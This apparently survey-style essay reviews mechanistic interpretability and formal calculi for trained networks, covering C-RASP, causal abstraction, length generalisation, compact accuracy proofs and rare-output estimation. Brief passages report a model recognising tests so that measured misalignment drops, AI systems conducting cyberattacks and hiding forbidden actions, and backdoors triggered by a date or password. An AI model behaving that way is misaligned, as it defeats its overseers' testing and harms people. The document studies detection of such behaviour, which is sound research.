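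Such proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. Solving satisfiability problems and training a network to fit its data are both intractable in the worst case, yet programs routinely handle industrial satisfiability formulas with huge numbers of variables, and training usually works. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. They can remove one part at a time, undoing any removal that changes the behaviour, until no single part can be removed without changing it. With 1,000 parts, this takes at most about 500,000 tests. The result may be larger than necessary, but it can still be small enough to read. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest questions that have efficient answers, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

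Each of those 500,000 tests is fast only if it uses a sample of inputs. Checking that a circuit matches the network on every input can be very slow in practice. Lee and colleagues' solver, for example, already struggled with sequences of eight tokens. The worst case also matters more if someone is hiding a behaviour, because they can choose a network that is hard to analyse.

The proofs are about how much computation the search takes, so a short description may exist even where no practical method can find it. But they suggest that no single tool will produce the smallest faithful description of every network.

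### How researchers have judged the prospects

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering transformers might explain current safety problems and anticipate those of future models. Two of the leading teams have since turned to other work.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, Engels and six colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, both their own and that of others. The obstacles they list include superposition, especially when features are spread across layers, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for one that a researcher has switched off, as u and v do in the example above. Explaining one pass through a modern model's layers also isn't enough,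 because the model often works through a long series of sampled tokens and uses outside tools. They saw no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones.

They also argued that safety work doesn't need a complete description. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted it from the model's internal activity. The rate rose to about 8%, even though the researchers understood very little of how the model worked. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

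The DeepMind researchers now choose tasks with measurable results, such as uncovering a goal that another team has trained into a model. They don't consider full reverse engineering useless, and they say they can't rule out that it would work with enough time and investment. But Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview.

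*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, explains a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their output could miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have done things that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These reasons are mostly about urgency, so a team could accept them and still believe that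 a full description is possible.

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will keep researchers from finding out. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important scientific discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers judge all methods by the same results, even though methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than those that don't, so work that produced understanding may not survive.

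Cammarata thinks the ambitious goal is now more realistic, because researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them. Cammarata calls the redesigned image model "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". A person couldn't examine 460,000 neurons one by one, but AI agents might. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions. Someone would still have to work out what the neurons do together, and even 4.6 million words of correct descriptions would not include rules for deducing what the model will never do.

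## What would a calculus of trained behaviour be, and what candidates exist?

The argument for a calculus that covers what training produces has three premises:

1. People can reason about a program because its parts have meanings, and the meanings combine by rule.
2. The weights of a trained network have no such level of description.
3. With such a level, people could derive properties of the network instead of sampling its outputs.

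Different authors support different parts of this argument. Hoare's proof about division supports the first premise. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies the same idea to networks. It separates a network's syntax (how its parts connect) from its semantics (what each part computes) and requires an explanation to fit both. Murfet and Troiani's *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which calls interpretability "the new (old) logic" in a footnote, proposes widening logic to cover the reasoning that emerges in learning machines.

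The second premise needs some care. Every layer of a network is an exactly defined function, and the layers combine by a simple rule, but the parts small enough to read have no defined meaning. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that computes A AND B but first rotates the pair (A, B) by 20°. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become roughly (0.94, −0.34), (0.34, 0.94) and (1.28, 0.60). The output neuron undoes the rotation and checks whether the two bits add up to 2. Neither of the two rotated numbers stands for A or B. Anyone who knows the angle can recover both bits, but a trained network doesn't come with that information.

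According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many informally assume that a network's activity encodes variables, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can understand. A calculus would have to state these assumptions precisely enough that they could be shown to be false.

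### Calculi of architecture

Several formal systems already describe neural networks, but they describe how networks fit together and not what training puts in them. Mathematicians who study approximation use the term "neural network calculus" for rules that build large networks from small ones. If one network computes g and another computes f, a rule joins them end to end to compute f(g(x)). The last matrix of the first network merges with the first matrix of the second, because

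W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Other rules place networks side by side or add their outputs. By tracking size at every step, mathematicians can prove that a network of a certain size can approximate a given function. A forum post, *causality and a cost semantics for neural networks*, similarly counts single operations. Each addition, multiplication or ReLU counts as 1, while constants and variables count as 0. Negating x counts as 1, subtraction as 2, and taking the larger of x and y, written ReLU(x − y) + y, as 4.

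Other accounts use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) treats semantics as a functor, which here means a mapping from sentences to meanings in which the meaning of a combination is the combination of the meanings. A neural network may compute such a mapping without having visible parts that match the parts of a sentence, and the framework treats this weaker property as worth having. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* defines a complete interpretation as one that explains every component in human terms. Two components that compute the same thing can't have different explanations just because they are in different places. This is a useful specification, but it doesn't supply the explanations.

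Rules like these hold for every transformer of a certain shape, including one with random weights, so they can't show what a particular transformer has learned. A calculus of trained behaviour needs expressions that change when the learned computation changes. Cajal is also a calculus, but its theorems are about programs that people write and do not extend to trained parts.

### C-RASP

C-RASP is the candidate closest to an ordinary logic. Yang and Chiang (2024) designed it in *Counting Like Transformers* as a version of RASP that compiles exactly into standard transformers. Each line of a program defines either a truth value or a whole number for every position i in the input string. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reduces the language to a few operations. A program can test which symbol is at position i, combine truth values with NOT and AND, count the positions up to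 i where a condition is true, and add, subtract or compare counts. The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position.

This program accepts strings of a's and b's in which no a comes after a b:

```
B(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_b(j)       how many b's so far
V(i) := Q_a(i) ∧ 1 ≤ B(i)     this is an a, and a b came earlier
C(i) := #[j ≤ i] V(j)         how many misplaced a's so far
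D(i) := C(i) ≤ 0              no misplaced a's so far
```

Q_b(j) is true if the symbol at position j is b, and # counts the positions where the condition after it holds. For the string "aabab", the program computes:

| | a | a | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| V | false | false | false | true | false |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | true | true | true | false | false |

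The last entry for D is false, so the program rejects the string.

Without running the program, we can deduce facts that each cover infinitely many inputs. C never goes down, so once D is false it stays false, and the program rejects every string that begins "aaba". Adding "b" to the end of an accepted string can't make V true, so the program accepts the longer string as well.

The program above has a counting depth of 2, because C counts something that depends on another count. We can also derive that no program of depth 1 can do this task. Such a program can use only how many times each symbol occurs and which symbol comes last. Both are the same for "aabb" and "abab", so it must give the two strings the same answer, but only "aabb" has its letters in the right order.

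The same program fits into one formula of a temporal logic that Yang and Chiang call Kₜ[#]:

#[Q_a ∧ (#[Q_b] ≥ 1)] = 0

Engineers use temporal logics to verify statements about systems that change over time, such as "the temperature never goes below zero". Yang and Chiang proved that C-RASP programs and formulas of the temporal logic Kₜ[#] recognise exactly the same sets of strings. They also proved that every formula compiles into a transformer that uses ordinary softmax attention and, unlike Tracr's transformers, works on inputs of any length. At position i, a head in the compiled transformer that attends equally to every position so far turns a count C into the share C/(i + 1), where the extra 1 is for the start marker. The bracket-checking network that Huang and colleagues decompiled had learned to use shares in much the same way.

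In the opposite direction, Yang and Chiang proved that any transformer of the kind they study has an equivalent Kₜ[#] formula if it stores numbers with fixed precision, as real transformers do. This is about as close as theorists have come to proving that trained networks can be described formally, though the formula may be far too long to read.

Derivation has a limit even when the program is short. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether the program accepts any string at all. The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. No such algorithm exists. Suppose a C-RASP program accepts exactly the inputs on which a network does something forbidden. Proving the network safe means proving that this program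 accepts nothing, and no algorithm can settle that question for all programs. There is also no algorithm that can decide whether any two C-RASP programs are equivalent.

Equivalence is easier to check for simpler programs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that if two one-layer programs with whole-number constants no larger than T differ at all, they differ on some string whose length grows no faster than T². A finite number of tests can therefore settle whether they are equivalent. For more complicated programs, people can still prove particular facts about individual programs, as they do with ordinary software.

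### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler description is faithful to a network, and unlike C-RASP, it is not tied to one language. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the description as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Three operations turn a detailed model into a simpler one: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Any way of matching groups of neurons to the variables of a description can be broken down into these operations.

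In one of their examples, a network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three ReLU neurons:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

For the inputs 7 and 4, the neurons give 3, 0 and 11, and half their sum is 7. The simplification goes as follows:

1. Drop y₃. The inputs are positive, so y₃ always equals x₁ + x₂, and the output is ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂).
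2. Merge y₁ and y₂ into one variable, y, whose value is the pair (y₁, y₂).
3. Merge the values of y, so that y is 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and 0 otherwise. The output is now yx₁ + (1 − y)x₂.

In words, the final description is "if the first number is at least as large as the second, return the first; otherwise, return the second".

Researchers can test a description with an interchange intervention, in which they replace some neurons' activity with the activity from a different input and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. Gupta and colleagues did this for InterpBench. Suppose the network runs on 7 and 4, but we set y₁ and y₂ to 0 and 3, the values they take for the inputs 2 and 5. The network's output is ½(0 + 3 + 11) = 7. The description from step 2 also predicts 7, but the description from step 3 predicts 4 because y is now 0.

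Geiger and colleagues present the final description as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right output for every pair of positive inputs. But step 3 discards the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the network uses, so the description wrongly predicts what the network does when someone edits it. The example shows how the rules work and how easily a natural simplification can make a description unfaithful.

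A description that passes every such test lets people predict the effects of edits from the description alone. Geiger and colleagues confirmed this for a hand-built network that sees two pairs of shapes and answers whether both pairs match or both differ. Because there are only three shapes, they could check all of the more than half a million possible swaps. Abstract interpretation, a method for proving things about ordinary software, is a special case of the theory. It might, for example, track only whether each variable is positive or negative.

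With larger networks, researchers can only sample the swaps. They report the share that come out as predicted, called interchange intervention accuracy. This average doesn't rule out rare exceptions. A person also has to propose the algorithm, since the theory provides a way to test descriptions but not to find them.

### Any algorithm in any network

A trained network usually spreads each variable over many neurons, so before swapping anything, researchers translate a layer's activity into new coordinates, as undoing the 20° rotation does in the AND example. They usually allow only linear translations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the restriction is essential. If any reversible translation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task counts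 as an abstraction of every network that performs the task.

The main assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. A complicated enough translation can then identify the input from the layer's activity and compute the algorithm's variables from that input, in which case the translation, not the network, carries out the algorithm.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In the main language task, a text introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights and trained flexible translations between their activity and a simple algorithm for the task. These translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. For a model with 410 million weights, a linear translation came close to 100% only once the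 model was fully trained and could do the task. Linear translations therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, while flexible translations did not.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes only that a perfect translation exists, and that it could be an extreme case of overfitting. The proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn the translation from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, their experiments measured accuracy on examples held back from training, so the problem is not purely theoretical. For one algorithm on a different task, accuracy never rose much above 50%, apparently because the translation was too small.

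Researchers can avoid the problem by accepting only linear translations, which fits the findings so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. But most searches have used linear methods, which would miss non-linear variables. The restriction is therefore an assumption about how networks store information, and causal abstraction itself does not justify it.

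### An algebra of representations

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks store structured information, such as word order, by combining each item, or filler, with its role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Without roles, adding up a vector for each word would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total.

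Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of each number in f multiplied by each number in r, and it represents the pair. The tables add up, and a matrix W and a vector b convert the sum into the vector that the network uses:

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Because the expression is a sum, the rules for replacing its parts are simple. If v(Q, M, Z) is the vector for the list Q, M, Z, then subtracting the part for "Z in third place" and adding the part for "U in third place" gives v(Q, M, U).

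McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, fits the vectors and W to a trained network's activity, then gives the resulting expression to the rest of the network in place of that activity. They tried this on four kinds of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. With roles that recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97.3% in all 12 combinations of network and task. However, roles that counted only from the left worked poorly for a recurrent network that reversed lists.

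They then replaced the vectors for the problem text at every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model, on six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms and predicting the output of Python code. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. They could also edit the model's activity by algebra. In the problem "−2 + 3 × −4", for example, they subtracted the parts for 3 and added the parts for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, including moving an adjective from one noun to another, the average success rate was 90.3%.

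These are strong results for a language model, and they allow derivations, since the algebra predicts how the output will change when part of the input changes. The algebra also worked on combinations of filler and role left out of the fitting, both for the small networks and for lists and simple sentences in other language models. But it covers only how a network stores a problem. It gives an expression for "7 + −6 × 3" but doesn't explain how the network multiplies. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

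People also have to propose the roles. For GPT-OSS-20b, the best results required different roles for each task, and all the inputs followed fixed patterns. A close fit doesn't show that the network uses every distinction in the expression. Roles that number positions from both ends will fit a network that uses positions from only one end, because the fitting can ignore the extra information.

### Programs as singularities

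Murfet and Troiani look for a program's structure in the landscape that learning moves through, where each position is a setting of the weights and its height is the error. Ordinary programs don't fit in this landscape because their code can't change gradually, so Murfet and Troiani use Turing machines that sometimes misread their own code. Each entry in the code becomes a set of probabilities, which can change smoothly. A correct program that never misreads its code is at a lowest point, and the shape of the landscape around it reflects how errors in the code affect the output. The lowest points are usually singularities, where the landscape is flat in some directions instead of curving up in all of them.

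For an entry i in the code and an input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the output wrong. The average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over all inputs determines how the ground curves when entries i and j vary together. Suppose there are two equally common inputs. Misreading entry 1 can spoil the first input in two ways and never affects the second. Misreading entry 2 can spoil the second input in one way and never affects the first. The averages are:

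| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Entry 2 | 0 | ½ |

The zeros mean that the entries affect different inputs, as they would if the program handled the two inputs separately. If two entries had identical effects on every input, the ground would be flat in some direction at this level of detail. Patterns of several simultaneous errors determine the finer details of the shape. For example, a program that corrects its own errors has unusually flat ground around it, because single errors do no harm.

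Two programs with the same outputs can have different shapes around them, so this approach can distinguish methods that output tests can't, as a faithful description must. The approach is also linked to description length. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) explains that the length of the shortest code for a program limits its learning coefficient. In singular learning theory, a low coefficient makes a solution easier for Bayesian inference to favour. This is only a limit, so a longer program could still have a lower coefficient than a shorter one.

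So far, this theory covers Turing machines, not trained networks. Murfet and Troiani fix the number of steps, use a finite set of inputs and work through three examples. They note that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare their results with. Their method also derives the shape from a known program, whereas a decompiler would have to find the program from the shape.

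### Do the symbols need labels?

Names such as "subject" and "misplaced a" make formal descriptions look easy to understand. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth objects that most of this apparent clarity comes from the names. The example is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The diagram looks very clear, but replacing its names with random strings removes that clarity without changing the mathematics. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

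Wentworth sees interpretability as the problem of connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world. Logic and probability don't solve it, and a node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron that seems to respond to trees. The label may even mislead people into thinking they know what the node represents.

Several commenters replied that structure still helps to some degree. One said that a model with 5 unlabelled numbers is obviously easier to understand than a network with 5,000, but conceded that neither would be understandable if they had a trillion and a quadrillion. Another argued that discovering that a network was running a known inference algorithm on a large diagram would be a huge advance, even if the diagram remained obscure. A third gave the example of game engines and epidemic simulators, which people can build and study even though they may be too complex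 for any one person to understand. However, those programs were written by people, who chose the names as they went.

Leonhart, the developer of Sutra, instead argues that equivalence can be checked without trusting any labels. If a program compiles to a network that behaves exactly like the trained one, its source is accurate whatever its variables are called. The C-RASP example supports this, because we could rename B, V, C and D at random and still prove that the program rejects every string beginning "aaba". The proof uses only the rules of the language and the input symbols, which anyone can see.

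But equivalence alone is a weak requirement, since a list of weights is equivalent to itself. The C-RASP program is useful because it is short and has rules for drawing conclusions. Equivalence can also be hard to establish, and no general method can decide it for all C-RASP programs.

The reply also does not help with properties that concern the world. Someone could in principle prove "the model never outputs this password" from a description with meaningless variable names, because the statement is about tokens. To prove "the model never helps anyone steal a password", they would first have to show that particular variables in the description track helping and stealing, including in situations unlike any they had tested. McCoy and colleagues could test a label such as "subject adjective" by editing the corresponding part and seeing whether the adjective moved in the output, but there is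 no equally simple check for whether an answer helps a thief.

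## Can a description of a network predict what it will do?

Nobody has a calculus that covers a whole trained network, but researchers can make some predictions from partial descriptions. They use the shortest program for a task to predict whether transformers will learn to do the task on inputs longer than those in training. They have also used an account of one network's mechanism to prove that its accuracy is above some minimum. Other methods use a network's weights or internal activity to estimate, without proof, how often it will produce a rare output.

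### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that it is likely under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. The task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
3. The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works on them but fails on longer inputs.

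The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer can represent in theory but is unlikely to learn. For example, a program can compare two positions or move one place along, but it can't divide a position number by two. RASP-L, like RASP, has no loops, so the conjecture fits ALTA's parity results, in which training did not find a short program that used a loop.

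Zhou and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most common token | yes | trained up to length 10, about 50% right at 60 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | yes | trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | yes | trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
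| Copy, repeated tokens | none known | failed |
| Add numbers | none known | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | none known | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to change the results. This is more convincing than explaining the seven results, because someone could invent a rule to fit those after seeing them. Parity has no RASP-L program because it seems to need a loop, but a transformer can avoid the loop by writing down its progress. They labelled each bit with a letter, so 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 became "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", and trained the network to write "+ c − d +". The plus sign means that the number of 1s so far is even, and each 1 flips the sign. Every step is now a small update that RASP-L can express. All the networks trained this way on inputs of up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate on 50-bit inputs.

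Addition improved in a similar way when the network wrote the digits of the answer in reverse, so that each carry depended on the digit it had just written. As the conjecture also predicted, networks got worse at finding the most common token when the researchers had them write out intermediate steps that look natural to people but require a longer RASP-L program.

In another test, a transformer was trained to detect whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five were always 1 during training, so it could have fit the training data without using them. A rival theory, that networks learn the simplest polynomial that fits the data, predicts that it would ignore them. But the shortest RASP-L program checks the whole input for a 0. The transformer did the same, and it was right on every test input with a 0 among the last five bits.

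Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights resemble the RASP-L program. The conjecture also gives no estimate of how much longer the inputs can get before a network fails. There is probably no practical way to find the shortest program for every task.

### A theorem about an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the conjecture into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section, and extended it so that a program can look a fixed number of places back and use repeating patterns of positions, such as "every third position".

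The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers every transformer that accepts up to n tokens and does the task perfectly on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses one with the lowest possible complexity, or very close to it. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and how strongly positions affect attention over long distances. If the task has a C-RASP program of this kind, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens once n is large enough.

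The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs reach that length. The theorem doesn't establish how large n has to be. Real training also uses only a sample of inputs and may not find the simplest solution.

The researchers also proved that some tasks have no such program. Suppose a network reads N tokens and must then process N more. If it follows a C-RASP program, all the information it needs from the first N tokens fits into about C log₂ N bits, where C depends on the program. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 adds only about C bits. But copying an arbitrary string of 0s and 1s requires 1,000 more bits, so every C-RASP program for copying must fail at some length.

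Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the networks extended to longer inputs when a C-RASP program for the task existed and failed when none did. The theory also correctly predicted which tasks transformers would succeed on without information about token positions. On 17 formal languages, the networks succeeded on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. Standard measures of difficulty from theoretical computer science were much worse at predicting the results.

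In one of the four failures, the strings contain the letters a, b and e, and the network must recognise those in which the last letter other than e is b. The task looks very easy, because a person only has to remember the latest a or b. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), the same limit explains why transformers keep making occasional errors on "flip-flop" tasks, which require them to remember the last value stored.

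### A prediction about a class of networks

Such a prediction doesn't use a network's weights, so it applies to a kind of network rather than a particular one. For each task, Huang, Yang and colleagues tried different model sizes and learning rates and chose the settings that worked best on inputs of 51 to 100 tokens. They also usually reported only runs that were perfect at the training lengths. Their results therefore show what a well-chosen transformer can learn.

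An individual transformer may fail on longer inputs even when its task has a program. Counting has a RASP-L program and the majority task with three interleaved strings has a C-RASP program, but almost all the networks trained on these two tasks in the D-RASP experiments failed on longer inputs. In the same experiments, one network worked on longer inputs for a language with no C-RASP program. The theorem doesn't rule out success at some longer lengths without a program.

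*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites networks that generalize from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500, but notes that all of them eventually get worse as inputs grow longer. It proves that no algorithm can learn perfectly general transformers in all cases, and that for one class of transformers, any learner needs exponentially long training strings.

The predictions also depend on the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers do better on copying, parity and addition when they repeat their layers more times for harder problems. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) extends C-RASP to vocabularies that grow with the input, but its guarantee also assumes an idealised learner.

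### Proving a minimum accuracy

The surest way to measure a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, but this soon becomes impractical. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the network works to guarantee a minimum accuracy with much less calculation. Most interpretability methods offer no such guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that most automatic methods for finding circuits can't guarantee that a circuit will remain faithful when the input changes slightly.

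In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

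The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.44. For the input 40, 30, 30, 30, the weight on 40 is about 3.44¹⁰, or 230,000, times the weight on each 30, so the head copies almost only 40. For 40, 39, 39, 39, the head puts only 3.44/(3.44 + 3) = 53% of its attention on 40. The network is therefore most likely to fail when the numbers are close together.

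Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by using the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last number is 7, and the other two are 12 and 25. If the network is right when both of the others are 12 and when both are 25, it must also be right when one is 12 and the other is 25. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, each with a few possible counts of each number. The proof assumes the worst possible order in each case, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because these networks almost ignore order.

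A proof can be even shorter if it checks many numbers at once. For example, it can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful one is always present. The table shows roughly how many arithmetic operations each kind of proof takes and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
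| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but with separate worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than running the network on every input. But it guarantees only that the network is wrong on at most about 787,000 inputs, and the actual number is about 13,000.

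The last two rows differ in how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network both add to the score of the correct answer. In one situation they add 0 and 5, and in another 5 and 0, so the total is always 5. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. If the researchers know that one part adds 5 whenever the other adds 0, they can consider the two together and guarantee a total of 5. Better understanding therefore gives a stronger guarantee for about the same amount of work.

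A compact proof is a demanding test of an explanation's faithfulness, because it assumes that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. With proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for networks whose attention more closely matched the description.

### Errors with no pattern

The main obstacle is small errors that follow no known pattern. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total will typically be about 10 away from zero. Unless we can show why they cancel, a proof must allow for a total 100 away from zero.

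Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced each of the matrices that determine attention with a simple approximation. The actual errors stayed small when the matrices were multiplied together, but the worst case the researchers had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with more layers, because errors have more chances to combine.

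Later work has extended compact proofs to more interesting tasks, such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock). Earlier researchers had explained most of a network that does this, but they treated its MLP as a black box or listed the MLP's output for every input, which does not shorten the explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces.

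*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers a broader family of operations that includes modular addition. The researchers obtained guarantees for a large fraction of their networks. Many of the others didn't fit their explanation, which shows that a failed proof can reveal a wrong explanation.

People have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main barrier to extending them to larger models. It proposes basing proofs on sparse crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but find features that several layers share. If this works, researchers could derive a proof from the learned features without working out a new one for each network.

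### Estimating without a proof

Gross and colleagues suggest reasoning about what typically happens instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies this approach. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

For example, suppose a network does something dangerous only when three features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If we assume they are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If we then learn that the first two are always active together, we revise the estimate to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. New information can overturn such an estimate, which isn't true of a proof. But making the estimate doesn't require running the network until the dangerous event happens,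 as sampling does.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any general procedure can accept all the good arguments of this kind and reject the misleading ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes requiring that a procedure be unable to predict its own errors. If it predicts that further arguments will raise an estimate on average, the estimate should already be higher.

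ARC is particularly interested in rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Even if conditions don't change, a system that answers a billion requests a day would have a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day.

### Rare outputs of small language models

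*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways of estimating how often a language model would rank a particular token first. The tests used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The rarest tokens would rank first only about four times in that many inputs, so their measured probabilities are rough.

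Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always find nothing. Importance sampling instead draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model outputs the token exactly when the input contains a particular word, which appears in one input in a million. If we choose inputs so that the word appears half the time, each hit should count as two millionths of a hit, which makes the average one in a million, the correct probability.

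Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final internal vector on a sample of inputs and splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. A sample of all 65,536 runs gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial vectors. Sorting makes it possible to count the vectors that would produce the token without checking each one.

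Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. However, it must find real inputs that produce the output, so if a developer has hidden a behavior behind a long password, the search will probably fail and the estimate will be zero. A method that extrapolates from ordinary activity might still detect that the behavior is possible, but the experiments did not test this.

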